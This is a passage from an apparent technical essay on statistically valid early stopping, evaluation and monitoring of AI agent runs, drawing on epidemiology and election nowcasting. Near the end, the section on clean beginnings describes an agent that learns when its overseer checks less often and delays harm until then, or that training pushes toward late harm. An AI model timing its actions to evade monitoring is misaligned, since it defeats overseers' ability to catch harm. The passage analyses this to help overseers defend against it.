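An agent that passes 9 of 12 tasks shows why. If the developer had planned to run 12 tasks, an agent with a true pass rate of 50% would do at least this well 7.3% of the time, which isn't significant at the 5% level. If the developer had planned to stop at the third failure, such an agent would last at least 12 tasks only 3.3% of the time, which is significant. But the likelihood ratio between a 70% and a 50% pass rate is the same under both plans:

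(0.7^9 × 0.3^3) / 0.5^12 ≈ 4.5

The stopping rule can't affect this ratio. The probability of seeing these results and then stopping is the probability of the results times the probability of stopping after them. The rule depends only on the results, so the second probability is the same for both pass rates and cancels.

Rouder checked the argument by simulating experiments. A coin flip set the true effect in each one to either zero or 0.4 standard deviations. Sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until there were 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with similar odds, the ratio of those from one hypothesis to those from the other matched the odds, just as it did when every experiment had a fixed size. In a version with a wider range of possible effects, the odds stayed accurate even when Rouder stopped each experiment at the first p-value below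 0.05.

A Bayesian is also much less likely to get a false result by waiting for one. Wagenmakers and Gronau (2019) point out in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* that when there is no effect, the evidence increasingly favours that conclusion as data accumulate, so a researcher who waits for evidence of an effect will probably never find it.

### Why the prior matters

In a discussion printed in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios don't depend on the stopping rule, but he didn't count this in favour of Bayesian methods: "My own feeling goes the other way." He was concerned about an investigator who deliberately stops once the results have moved far enough from some chosen value.

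De Heide and Grünwald (2017) point out in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that Rouder's result depends on drawing the true effects from the same prior that the analysis uses. Few researchers believe their prior firmly enough to assume this, and many use a default chosen for mathematical convenience. One popular default, applied to the growth of corn, would give a new fertiliser more than a one-in-twenty chance of adding six metres to the average plant.

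De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulation with one fixed, realistic effect instead of drawing effects from the prior. With a fixed number of observations, the stated odds were slightly off. With optional stopping, they were much further off, and they were too high in experiments that stopped early.

The same can happen with agents. Suppose half of all updates leave an agent's pass rate at 50% and half raise it to 55%, but the developer assumes that a successful update raises it to 70%. Starting from even odds that the update helped, the developer multiplies the odds by 1.4 for each pass and 0.6 for each failure, and stops when they reach 10 to 1. If the tasks never run out, roughly 9% of the unchanged agents and 29% of the improved ones will reach that threshold. The developer will then report odds of at least 10 to 1 that the update helped, but the true odds among these reports are about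 3 to 1.

The limit on false alarms still holds despite this mistake, since fewer than 10% of the unchanged agents reach 10. De Heide and Grünwald explain that the limit holds whenever the hypothesis under test is a single, fully specified distribution, such as a pass rate of exactly 50%. Polson and colleagues note that if the hypothesis covers many pass rates, the limit generally holds only on average over the prior for those rates. Guaranteeing it for every rate takes a different construction.

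Rouder therefore disagrees with de Heide and Grünwald less about the mathematics than about which claim matters. A developer with a well-founded prior can ignore the stopping rule when revising that prior. De Heide and Grünwald's warning seems more relevant to most evaluations, because developers rarely know how large an improvement to expect from an update.

Both sides also need the right probability for each result at the point where it arrives. *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), a post on the blog Error Statistics, quotes Edwards, Lindman and Savage applying their principle even to data that are neither independent nor identically distributed. Tasks may therefore come in any order, as long as the calculation accounts for that order. Any analysis, Bayesian or not, will go wrong if it treats the first tasks as typical of the rest when they aren't.

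### A suite sorted by difficulty

Suppose a test suite has 60 easy tasks followed by 40 hard ones, and an agent passes 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Its score on the whole suite is (54 + 8)/100 = 62%. After 30 tasks, it has passed 27, so its score is 90%. The score stays near 90% until task 60, falls to about 73% by task 80 and reaches 62% only at the end.

Methods that assume a constant pass rate make this error look like a firm result. After 30 tasks, a standard 95% interval runs from 74% to 97%. An e-process that tests a pass rate of 62% against one of 90% reaches 427, and 20 is enough to reject 62% at the 5% level. A Bayesian analysis that starts with all pass rates equally likely gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that the true rate is 62% or lower.

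A developer who had decided in advance to run 30 tasks would get the same 90%, so optional stopping isn't to blame. A developer who knows how the suite is sorted can at least describe the uncertainty correctly. The easy tasks contribute about 54 points and the hard ones between 0 and 40, so the whole-suite score could be from about 54% to 94%.

Shuffling the suite before starting removes the bias. Thirty tasks drawn at random include 18 easy and 12 hard ones on average, with an expected score of 62%. A single sample can still contain too many easy tasks, which contributes to a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points.

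Sampling by difficulty group removes that source of error. If the developer draws 18 easy tasks and 12 hard ones, at random within each group, the standard error falls to about 5.3 points. Simple random sampling would need about 46 tasks to be as precise. The developer could also draw 15 from each group, but would then have to weight the results by each group's share of the suite. The unweighted score would be 55%, while the weighted score would be the correct 62% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20%). Poor difficulty labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the draw within each group is still random.

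Random order protects the estimate only if the developer waits for every task drawn to finish. Counting only the first 30 to finish would bring back the bias towards quick tasks.

### Stopping a whole evaluation early

EarlyEval saves money by ending individual runs early. Several methods from 2026 do so by using fewer tasks or labels instead, and they limit the chance of a wrong conclusion no matter how the developer decides when to stop.

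Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a model's average score on a fixed set of N questions. They use earlier models' results to predict how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly, then draw questions at random with known probabilities. In one version of the method, each answer gives an estimate of the score on the whole set:

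estimate = average prediction + (result - prediction for this question) / (N × probability of drawing it)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the predictions for the sorted suite are exactly right and every task is equally likely to come up, the formula becomes 62% plus the result minus the prediction.

| Task drawn | Estimate if passed | Estimate if failed | Average estimate |
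|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, predicted 90% | 72% | -28% | 62% |
| Hard, predicted 20% | 142% | 42% | 62% |

An easy task no longer pulls the estimate upwards, because the formula allows for how easy it is. If the predictions are wrong, these averages will differ between easy and hard tasks, but random drawing still keeps the overall average at 62%, so the estimate remains unbiased. Good predictions make it more precise.

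To decide when to stop, Hsu and Shekhar keep a separate e-process for each possible score and discard a score once the evidence against it reaches 20. The remaining scores form a *confidence sequence*, a range that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true score at every look. The developer can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough.

The savings vary too much for one figure to describe them. In experiments with simulated models, no way of choosing questions was always best, and drawing them uniformly was often competitive. In some settings the range was still too wide after 500 questions, the size of the whole set. Hsu and Shekhar also warn that when a method takes questions in a fixed order, the range may narrow slowly if many easy ones come first.

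*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) helps a developer decide whether an update has made a model better, worse or about the same. An AI judge predicts the outcome for every prompt, and its predictions help determine which prompts people label. People label these prompts one at a time until the evidence is conclusive.

Labeling mostly the prompts that the judge is unsure about can slow the evaluation down. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a prompt correctly, and people label that prompt at a fiftieth of the usual rate. The formula divides the judge's error by that low rate, so if only the old version turned out to be correct, this one label would lower the estimate by about 100, even though the true change can only be between -1 and 1. The method must keep every bet small in case this happens,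 so evidence builds up slowly even if it never does.

Zhou and colleagues therefore set a minimum labelling rate for each prompt, based on how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. This took fewer labels than any other method they tried, both in simulations and in tests on two sets of questions. The older approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

When a leaderboard compares two models, one may be better on some questions and worse on others. If the questions that favour model A come first, A may seem clearly better even though the two have the same average. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, show by simulation that a method built for a stream of interchangeable questions can certify false advantages when models differ in this way. It can also do so when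 results within a conversation depend on each other.

Their own method updates the evidence only after every model has completed the whole benchmark, so the order of questions within a pass can't favour any model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it settled 41 of 45 comparisons between ten models after two passes, 67% fewer than the best competing method needed. Two passes still take twice as much computation as the single pass used for many published rankings, but 9 of the 20 single passes in this experiment ranked the models differently from all 20 combined.

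The guarantee requires the passes to be independent and the models to stay the same. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't ensure independence if the passes share a cache or depend on the state of the same provider. An agent that keeps notes from one pass to the next would also break the independence assumption.

### A valid test can come with an exaggerated score

Even if a stopping rule limits false claims, the score when an evaluation stops may be too high. Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks drawn in random order. The developer runs 10 tasks, stops if the agent passes at least 8, and otherwise runs 10 more. About 17% of such evaluations stop early, with an average score of 83%. The rest average 58%, because they exclude the evaluations with the best first 10 results.

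Across all evaluations the average reported score is 62%, so the bias is only about 2 points. But someone who sees only the evaluations that stopped early will overestimate the agent by 23 points. Dividing all the passes by all the tasks gives exactly 60%, because each evaluation that stopped early then contributes only 10 tasks. A confidence sequence would still limit the chance of excluding the true rate, but its range would tend to be too high when a lucky start caused the stop.

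Medical researchers have had the same argument about trials that end early because a treatment appears to work. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 trials of the same questions that had not stopped early. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If a treatment cut the risk of a bad outcome to 80% of its usual level in the full trials, it would typically have appeared to cut it to about 57% in the stopped ones.

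Freidlin and Korn had already responded to this kind of concern in *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit* (2009), arguing that the exaggeration is negligible in trials that have a well-designed monitoring plan and have collected at least half of their planned data. The invented evaluation supports both positions. Its early stops exaggerate badly because they rest on only 10 tasks. With batches of 100 tasks and a rule that again stops the luckiest sixth, the exaggeration would be about 7 points instead of 23.

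The example also shows why comparing stopped trials with completed ones overstates the error. The stopped evaluations are 23 points too high, but they differ from the completed ones by 25 points because the completed ones are slightly too low. Leaving the stopped evaluations out of a combined estimate would therefore make it too low. A developer who stops an evaluation early can report the stopping rule along with the score, or use the early result only to make a decision and estimate the score from a new random sample.

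### When the budget ends the run

A limit on tokens, time or money also ends runs early. The limit applies regardless of how good the results look, but it turns runs that might have succeeded into failures. Such failures can be common, as they were in the SWE-smith tests described earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of larger token budgets in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Its agents attacked simulated computer networks, including a company network that took 32 steps to compromise. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. A test that ended at 10 million tokens would have understated what the same models could do with more.

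A score measured under a token limit is right for customers who will use the agent under the same limit, but an attacker can choose a higher one. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs succeed within the limit, 25 end in a wrong answer and 35 run out of tokens. The success rate is 40% under that limit, but with no limit it could be anywhere from 40% to 75%.

A token limit can also change which agent looks better. One agent might solve 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 42% with 10 million, while another solves 30% with the smaller limit and 60% with the larger. Reporting scores at several limits, with the share of runs each one cut off, would show this. If an agent can see its limit, the developer should run a separate test at each one, because an agent with more tokens may explore for longer from the start.

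## How can a verdict allow for evidence that has yet to arrive?

When some runs in an evaluation have no result yet, the agent's success rate could lie in a wide range. A developer who knows how long the same agent's earlier successes and failures took can often narrow that range. Health departments have a similar problem, because many of the people who fell ill this week won't appear in their records until later. Epidemiologists estimate the full number from the incomplete one and call this *nowcasting*.

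### Cases that nobody has reported yet

McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, trace the method to insurance, where companies had to estimate claims for accidents that nobody had yet reported. The calculation starts from a table with a row for each week in which people fell ill and a column for each reporting delay. In this invented example, every report arrives within two weeks.

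| Week of illness | Reported the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 120 |
| 3 | 80 | 48 | – | 128 |
| 4 | 100 | – | – | 100 |

Judging by the last column, the outbreak peaked in week 3. But in the two complete weeks, 50% of the reports arrived in the same week and 80% by the week after. The simplest correction is

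estimated total = count so far / share usually reported by now

This gives 128/0.8 = 160 cases for week 3 and 100/0.5 = 200 for week 4, so the outbreak is still growing.

The shares have to come from weeks whose reports have had time to arrive. Of all 448 reports in the table, 290 (65%) arrived in the same week, but that share is so high only because the slow reports from weeks 3 and 4 are still missing. Dividing by 65% would give about 154 cases for week 4, which is far too low. Statisticians call this problem *right truncation*. *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak*, which tracked a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, allows for it using a framework that Lawless published in 1994 for events that have occurred but have not yet been reported. A developer who estimates how long runs last from only the finished runs in a current batch will make the same mistake.

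The estimate is unreliable when only a small share of the evidence has arrived. McGough and colleagues tested their method on dengue fever in Puerto Rico, where only about 4% of cases reached the records in the week of illness, and on flu-like illness in the United States, where 82% did. The relative root mean square error was 0.60 for dengue and 0.07 for flu-like illness. Dividing the number of dengue reports by 4% counts each report as 25 cases. In one week of August 2010, first-week dengue reports jumped by 17, which would have added 425 cases to an estimate made this way. McGough and colleagues' method also uses the numbers from previous weeks, but it still greatly overestimated the number of cases that week.

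The correction also fails when delays change. If a faster laboratory raised the same-week share in the table from 50% to 60%, the 100 reports in week 4 would mean 167 cases, not 200. To measure this, McGough and colleagues kept the true counts of flu-like illness but simulated faster reporting in weeks with many cases. Their method's relative error rose from 0.07 to 0.30, and an older method's rose from 0.06 to 0.62.

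An analyst can learn the delays from recent weeks only, but a short window holds little data. For dengue, a five-week window gave a relative error of 7.4, while windows of 12 to 104 weeks gave 0.60 to 0.66. The best window length depends on the disease and the reporting system. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* found that a two-week window beat a three-week one in the spring of 2020, when the median delay was two days. Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, instead used a model that lets delays vary over time and by weekday.

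It helps to know about a change before it shows up in the data. According to *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, the modellers worked inside the teams that collected and processed the reports, so they could build each change in processing into the model as it happened. AI developers are in a similar position because they know when they updated their own agent's model or tools.

### Two simple death rates

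Early in an epidemic, doctors want to know what share of patients will die, but many patients are still in hospital. One simple ratio divides deaths by all known cases, and another divides them by the cases that have ended in death or recovery. For the 100 runs at step 20 described earlier, the corresponding success rates were 25% of all runs and 83% of finished runs, while the true rate was 50%.

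Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2005) tested both ratios in *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio*, using the 2003 Hong Kong outbreak of SARS, a severe lung infection. In the first week of April, 86% of patients still had no known outcome. Deaths divided by cases was much too low at first and rose as patients died, which led some people to conclude that the virus was becoming deadlier. *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis* puts this ratio at 5.3% on 17 April and 17.0% at the end of the outbreak.

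Deaths divided by finished cases did much better. This ratio was reasonable at most of the dates Ghani and colleagues checked, although it was too low on 16 April. It worked because patients who died and patients who went home both spent an average of 23 days in hospital. If deaths come sooner than recoveries, the ratio will be too high at first. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* used it in Wuhan in January 2020, when four patients had died and 25 had recovered. The estimate was 14% (95% interval 3.9% to 32%), and the paper warned that this would be too high if deaths kept being reported without a matching rise in reported recoveries.

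Epidemiologists can correct the first ratio for the delay. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) adjusts it by an underestimation factor based on the usual time from first symptoms to death. This is close to dividing a case count by the share usually reported by now. The factor would have to be about 0.31 to turn Hong Kong's 5.3% into 17.0%.

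Ghani and colleagues propose a method that also uses the patients who are still in hospital. For each day after admission, it calculates what share of the patients still in hospital that day died and what share went home. Patients admitted long ago supply the figures for the later days, and recent patients add to the figures for the earlier ones. Combining the daily figures gives the chances of having died and of having gone home by the longest stay observed so far. The method then assumes that the remaining patients will die or recover in the same ratio. When more than 60% of outcomes are unknown, Ghani and colleagues recommend instead reporting a range, with one end assuming no further deaths and the other no further recoveries.

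This method wouldn't correct the tally of 100 runs. They all started together and none has gone beyond step 20, so there is no evidence about what happens later. The method would divide the 70 unfinished runs in the same five-to-one ratio as the finished ones and give 83% again. The range would be 25% to 95%, which includes the true rate but is too wide to be much use. If the developer had started the runs at different times, the older ones would provide evidence of how the later steps usually go.

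### Correcting the tally of 100 runs

No published study seems to have tested this kind of delay correction on AI agents, so the calculations below for agents are derivations.

Suppose the agent's earlier runs, all finished, show that half of its successes end by step 20 but only a tenth of its failures do. In the new batch, 25 successes and 5 failures have ended by then. Dividing each count by its own share gives

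successes: 25 / 0.5 = 50

failures: 5 / 0.1 = 50

The estimated success rate is 50%, which is correct. The estimate of successes is more precise than the estimate of failures, because each early success represents only two runs, while each early failure represents ten. If exactly 50 runs will succeed and 50 will fail, the standard error is about 7 runs for the estimated successes and 21 for the estimated failures. The developer should therefore rely mainly on the estimate of successes.

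The developer can check the two estimates by adding them, since they should total roughly the 100 runs started. This check matters most after an update. In *T1*, training raised an agent's success rate but also tripled the length of its average run. Suppose an updated agent will succeed in 64 of its 100 runs and fail in 36, but only 16 of the successes and 2 of the failures end by step 20. The old shares would give estimates of 32 successes and 20 failures. The better agent would look worse than its predecessor, but the developer could tell from the total of 52 that the shares are out of date.

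This check doesn't detect every change. If successes have become slower and failures faster, 20 successes and 6 failures might have ended by step 20. The estimates would then be 40 successes and 60 failures, which add up to 100 even if the true numbers are still 50 and 50.

### Why late votes lean one way

The shares also depend on the mixture of tasks, and election analysts have long dealt with similar mixtures. In *Explaining the Blue Shift in Election Canvassing*, Foley and Stewart (2020) studied votes counted after Election Day in US presidential elections from 1948 to 2016. From 2004, these late votes increasingly favoured the Democrats. States with more mail and provisional ballots had more late votes, but the number of such ballots wasn't associated with the size of the shift towards the Democrats. The number of missing votes therefore doesn't show how far they will move the result.

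Curiel, Stewart and Williams (2021), in *One Shift, Two Shifts, Red Shift, Blue Shift*, trace the pattern of the 2020 count to differences between counties and between ways of voting. Three hours after the polls closed, the counties that Donald Trump won had reported 70.4% of their votes, while those that Joe Biden won had reported 60.6%, partly because large cities take longer to count. Democrats also used mail ballots more, which affected the pattern too. In Georgia, officials had counted 99.5% of the Election Day votes after seven hours but needed 80 hours to count the same share of mail ballots.

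An analyst can allow for these differences by comparing uncounted ballots with counted ballots of the same type. In a hypothetical county, 60% of the votes are cast on Election Day and 40% by mail. One candidate wins 45% of the Election Day vote and 65% of the mail vote, for a final result of 53%. At midnight, officials have counted every Election Day vote but only a quarter of the mail, and the candidate has 48%. If the analyst assumes that the remaining mail ballots will divide like those already counted, the forecast is 53%.

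The same adjustment works for a test suite. The earlier suite had 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, with pass rates of 90% and 20%. If all the easy runs and only ten hard ones have finished, the score so far is 56 out of 70, or 80%. Applying the 20% pass rate to the 30 missing hard runs lowers the estimate to the correct 62%.

This assumes that the early results within each group are typical of the group. Curiel and colleagues note that the first batches of mail may favour Biden more than later ones if his supporters posted their ballots sooner. Similarly, the quicker runs of a single task may succeed more often. Grouping by task removes the bias from differences between tasks, but the developer still needs separate delay shares for successes and failures within each group.

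The pattern also depends on when the clock starts. Curiel and colleagues started each state's clock when its own polls closed, and found that Biden had 56.8% of the two-party vote after one hour, compared with 52.3% in the final count. By the sixth hour he had dropped slightly below his final share. Pantazi (2026), in *Charted*, used one clock for the whole country to study House and Senate races. In every national election since 2018, the count at 9pm Eastern time was 4 to 9 percentage points more Republican than the final result, mostly because Florida and other right-leaning states report early.

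A national correction would still be wrong for many states. Pantazi found that the early count was more Democratic than the final result every year from 2020 to 2024 in 19 states and more Republican every year in nine, while 13 had no consistent tilt. Counting rules also change. Before the 2024 election, Stewart pointed out in *Blue Shift, Red Shift?* that Georgia now required counties to report early and mail votes within an hour of the polls closing. This could release 75% to 80% of the state's votes at once, so the 2020 pattern was no longer a good guide there.

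People who don't expect a shift may take it for a sign of fraud. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, call this the "early-count mirage". In Bolivia in 2019, President Evo Morales led by 7.87 points with about 83% of voting booths counted, and by 10.15 points when officials next published results, just enough to avoid a second round. Election observers reported an unexplained surge in the final 5% of the count, and Morales resigned amid protests. Idrobo and colleagues found that the surge came from errors in the observers' analysis and that the ordinary counting process could explain the trend, though they add that this doesn't rule out fraud. Similarly, a falling pass rate late in an evaluation is weak evidence that the agent has become worse, unless it falls further than the order of the tasks would predict.

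### Signals that arrive at different times

A monitor of a single run may use signals that become available at different steps. For example, an agent's searches are visible from the start, but its test results come much later. Economists have the same problem when they estimate gross domestic product (GDP) growth before the official figure comes out.

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, estimated US GDP from about 200 monthly series, which agencies publish in 35 releases each month. On any given day, some series already include the current month and others stop a month or more earlier, so the table of data has a "jagged edge". The model summarises all the series by two common factors that rise and fall with the economy. It gives missing entries no weight by treating them as measurements with infinite error, and estimates the factors from the remaining entries. The model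 updates its GDP estimate with each new release.

More data generally made the estimate more accurate, but the value of a release depended heavily on its timing. A survey of businesses around Philadelphia had a large effect because it was the first release with information about the current month. Industrial production added little because earlier releases already contained most of the same information. If two releases carry the same information, only the earlier one improves the estimate. Before the employment report came out in the second month of the quarter, the model was less accurate in a test on past data than an assumption of constant growth.

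A monitor could treat missing signals the same way, so that the lack of test results at step 12 of the billing run wouldn't count against the agent. But the economic model also assumes that releases follow nearly the same calendar every month, so a missing figure isn't evidence about the economy. The timing of an agent's signals depends on how its work is going, so a delay in test results can itself be evidence of trouble.

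### What a clean beginning is worth

An overseer can also use a delay model to work out how much to relax after a series of harmless steps. Suppose that 2% of an agent's runs are harmful, or 20 in every 1,000. If the harm is visible by a certain step in a tenth of the harmful runs, 18 harmful runs remain among the 998 that still look clean. The chance that a clean-looking run is harmful has fallen only from 2% to 1.8%. If the harm is visible by that step in half of the harmful runs, 10 remain among 990, and the chance is 1.0%.

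In general, if p is the share of runs that are harmful and F is the share of harmful runs that have shown the harm by this step,

remaining probability = p(1 - F) / (1 - pF)

When harm is rare, this is close to p(1 - F). The number of clean steps doesn't appear in the formula, and twelve clean steps are no evidence that a run is harmless if no harmful run shows its harm that early.

A monitor that misses some of the harm provides less reassurance. If it detects a share d of the harm that has appeared, F × d replaces F. With F = 50% and a detection rate of 60%, 14 harmful runs remain among 994, or 1.4%. If the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless runs and the overseer sets all flagged runs aside, the harmful share of the remaining runs rises to 1.6% (14 of 896).

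The formula covers every run that has shown no harm so far, including those that have finished. Live monitoring requires the figure for runs that are still going, which can be quite different. If F is 50% but half of the harmless runs have also ended, 10 harmful runs remain among 500 and the chance is back at 2.0%. If three quarters of the harmless runs have ended, the chance is 3.9%. A long run with a clean record can therefore be riskier than one that has just started.

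F has to be a function of the step number, because a live monitor can't tell what fraction of the run is complete. If half of all harmful runs show the harm at step 30 and the other half at step 150, F is 50% from step 30 to step 149, even if both steps fall three quarters of the way through their runs.

An overseer could also count from an event that the monitor can detect, as Curiel and colleagues did when they started each state's clock at the close of its polls. For misuse of the database password, the count could start when the agent finds the password. F is 0 before then, and afterwards it depends on how many steps agents usually take between finding a password and misusing it.

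### Where the timing of harm could come from

The best source for F would be a large collection of real harmful runs, but Anthropic's search of its own records found only four serious incidents. If two of four such incidents had shown harm by a given step, the estimate of F would be 50%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 93%. With p at 2%, the remaining probability could range from 0.1% to 1.9%, and p is also uncertain.

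Known incidents are also a biased sample if harm that appears early is easier to find. Overseers have not yet discovered some of the harmful runs of recent months, just as the table of disease reports lacks those that are slow to arrive. If the undiscovered runs tend to be ones where the harm came late or was hard to see, an F based on known incidents will be too high, and a clean beginning will look more reassuring than it is.

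Built tests can supply many more harmful runs, and the researchers who build them know exactly which runs contain harm and at which step. But the researchers also partly decide when the harm appears, so these tests are more useful for estimating the detection rate d than for estimating F.

A new agent may follow a different schedule from the old one. If it takes twice as many steps to do the same work, its F at step 20 will equal the old agent's at step 10. An overseer using the old figures would then relax too early. Recent runs of the new agent can show whether its ordinary work has slowed down, even before it has produced any harmful cases, but harm may not slow down at the same rate.

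An agent that adapts to its monitor is a harder problem. Suppose F is 50% at step 30, so the overseer checks less often from then on. An agent that learned of this could wait until step 31 to do harm. The true F at step 30 would then be 0, and the chance of harm would still be 2% when the overseer believed it was 1%. Training could have a similar effect without any planning by the agent, if it penalised harmful runs caught early and missed those in which the harm comes late. An overseer who suspects either of these can set F to 0. A clean beginning then leaves the estimate at 2%, or above 2% if many harmless runs have already ended.

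## What is lost when a run is stopped on partial evidence?

Stopping a run saves the cost of its remaining steps and gives up whatever chance of success it still had. Suppose a solved task is worth V, the remaining steps cost c, and the success probability given the prefix is q. An owner who can't try the task again should stop when

q × V < c

If fixing the billing bug is worth $20 and the rest of the run will cost $2, the owner should stop once the chance of success falls below 10%. The money already spent doesn't matter, because stopping won't bring it back.

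This threshold is too high if the next few steps will be informative. Suppose the chance of success is 8%, and the agent can spend $0.50 on a test that has a one-in-five chance of passing. A pass raises the chance of success to 40%, and a fail lowers it to zero. Running the test and continuing only after a pass costs $0.80 on average ($0.50 plus a fifth of the other $1.50). The average return is 0.08 × $20 = $1.60, so this is better than stopping at once.

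The option of starting again can raise the threshold. If a fresh attempt costs $3 and succeeds half the time, a success costs $6 on average. Finishing the present run for $2 is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 2/6, or 33%. If fresh attempts succeed only one time in ten, a success costs $30 on average. That is more than a success is worth, so starting again isn't worthwhile and the threshold is 10% again.

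The owner also needs to know what share of the flagged runs would have succeeded. Suppose 80 of 100 runs would succeed, and a monitor flags 5% of those and half of the 20 failing runs. It stops 14 runs, 4 of which would have succeeded. At the prices above, this saves $28 and loses $80. If only 20 of the 100 runs would succeed, the same monitor stops 41 runs, only one of which would have succeeded, so it saves $82 and loses $20. A monitor with the same error rates can therefore save money overall on hard tasks but lose money on easy ones.

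### What stopping saved in tests

FailFast, the monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, is a small language model that reads a coding task and the agent's last eight steps. It was trained on the final outcomes of runs, the share of failing tests that each partial patch fixed, and pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. It raises no alarms before step 20. With thresholds set to stop about 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models.

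FailFast saved the most tokens on Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded in 66.6% of 500 test runs. FailFast stopped 67 of those runs, about 16 of which would have succeeded. This lowers the success rate to about 63% and reduces the tokens spent per solved task by about 16%. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% of tokens under the same limit, so more than half of the saving was possible without reading the run.

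*AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the energy used by agents that run on a laptop. Its classifier uses signals such as the least probable words in each step. In simulations on recorded runs, it cut the energy wasted on failures by 15% to 20% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. Stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes the energy already used, so some attempts to stop very early increased the waste on one set of research questions. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the classifier did no better than simple baselines.

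In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check coding runs every three steps from step 5. They report the cost per solve, which is the total spent on runs and monitoring divided by the number of successes that remain. The last column of the table, derived from their figures, gives a break-even value for a solve as a multiple of the cost per solve without the monitor. If a solve is worth less than this, the monitor's savings outweigh the value of the solves it loses.

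| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per solve | Successes lost | Stopping pays if a solve is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | -4.5% | 1.0% | 5.5 times its cost |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 0% | – |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | -24.2% | 27.8% | 1.6 times its cost |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -30.6% | 8.4% | 4.3 times its cost |

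Stopping runs early can lower the cost per solved task and still leave the owner worse off. In the third row, total spending fell by about 45%, but the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. If a solved task is worth more than 1.6 times its average cost without the monitor, the owner would have been better off letting every run finish.

That row also shows that a threshold can transfer badly to a new benchmark. Liang and colleagues used successful runs from a different benchmark to set the threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna, aiming to lose at most 5% of successes. The actual loss was 1.0% on one new benchmark and 27.8% on the other.

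A more accurate monitor can be a worse investment. Claude Opus 5 ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study, but its checks cost $127 over 425 runs, and the cost per solve rose by 34.7%.

### Changing a run instead of ending it

Ending a run can save money, but it can't turn a failure into a success. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested two interventions that might rescue a failing run. A small critic model predicted failure during the run. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

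The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, although this pooled figure comes from only 21 test tasks. On HotpotQA, the interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. Qwen-3-8B lost at least 2.3 points, and GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 3.6.

The critic's wrong predictions explain only part of the harm from its interventions. Qwen-3-8B succeeded in 57.0% of runs without interventions, 51.0% with the critic, and 49.0% with interventions made as often as the critic's but at random steps. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After a rollback, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search.

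Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple formula:

change in success rate = p × r - (1 - p) × d

The intervention helps only if p, the failure rate without interventions, is above d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins. In a pilot test on ALFWorld, a simulated household, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so p had to exceed 82%. It was 89%, which means that out of 100 runs, the intervention would rescue about 11 of the 89 failing ones and ruin about 6 of the 11 successful ones. In the full test, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, close to the smallest effect the test could detect.

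Better prediction would help only a little. If the system had intervened only in HotpotQA runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running every task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points.

Li and colleagues also got better results by waiting for the end of the run. They compared two systems that used an agent's stated confidence on research tasks. One made the agent stop and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other let the run finish and, if the final confidence was below 90%, started again and told the agent that its last answer was probably wrong. With similar numbers of steps, retrying gave higher accuracy for both models tested and on all three benchmarks. At the end of a run, confidence below 90% identified 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed. Retrying doesn't shorten the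 first attempt, however, so it is useful for improving accuracy but not for reducing computation.

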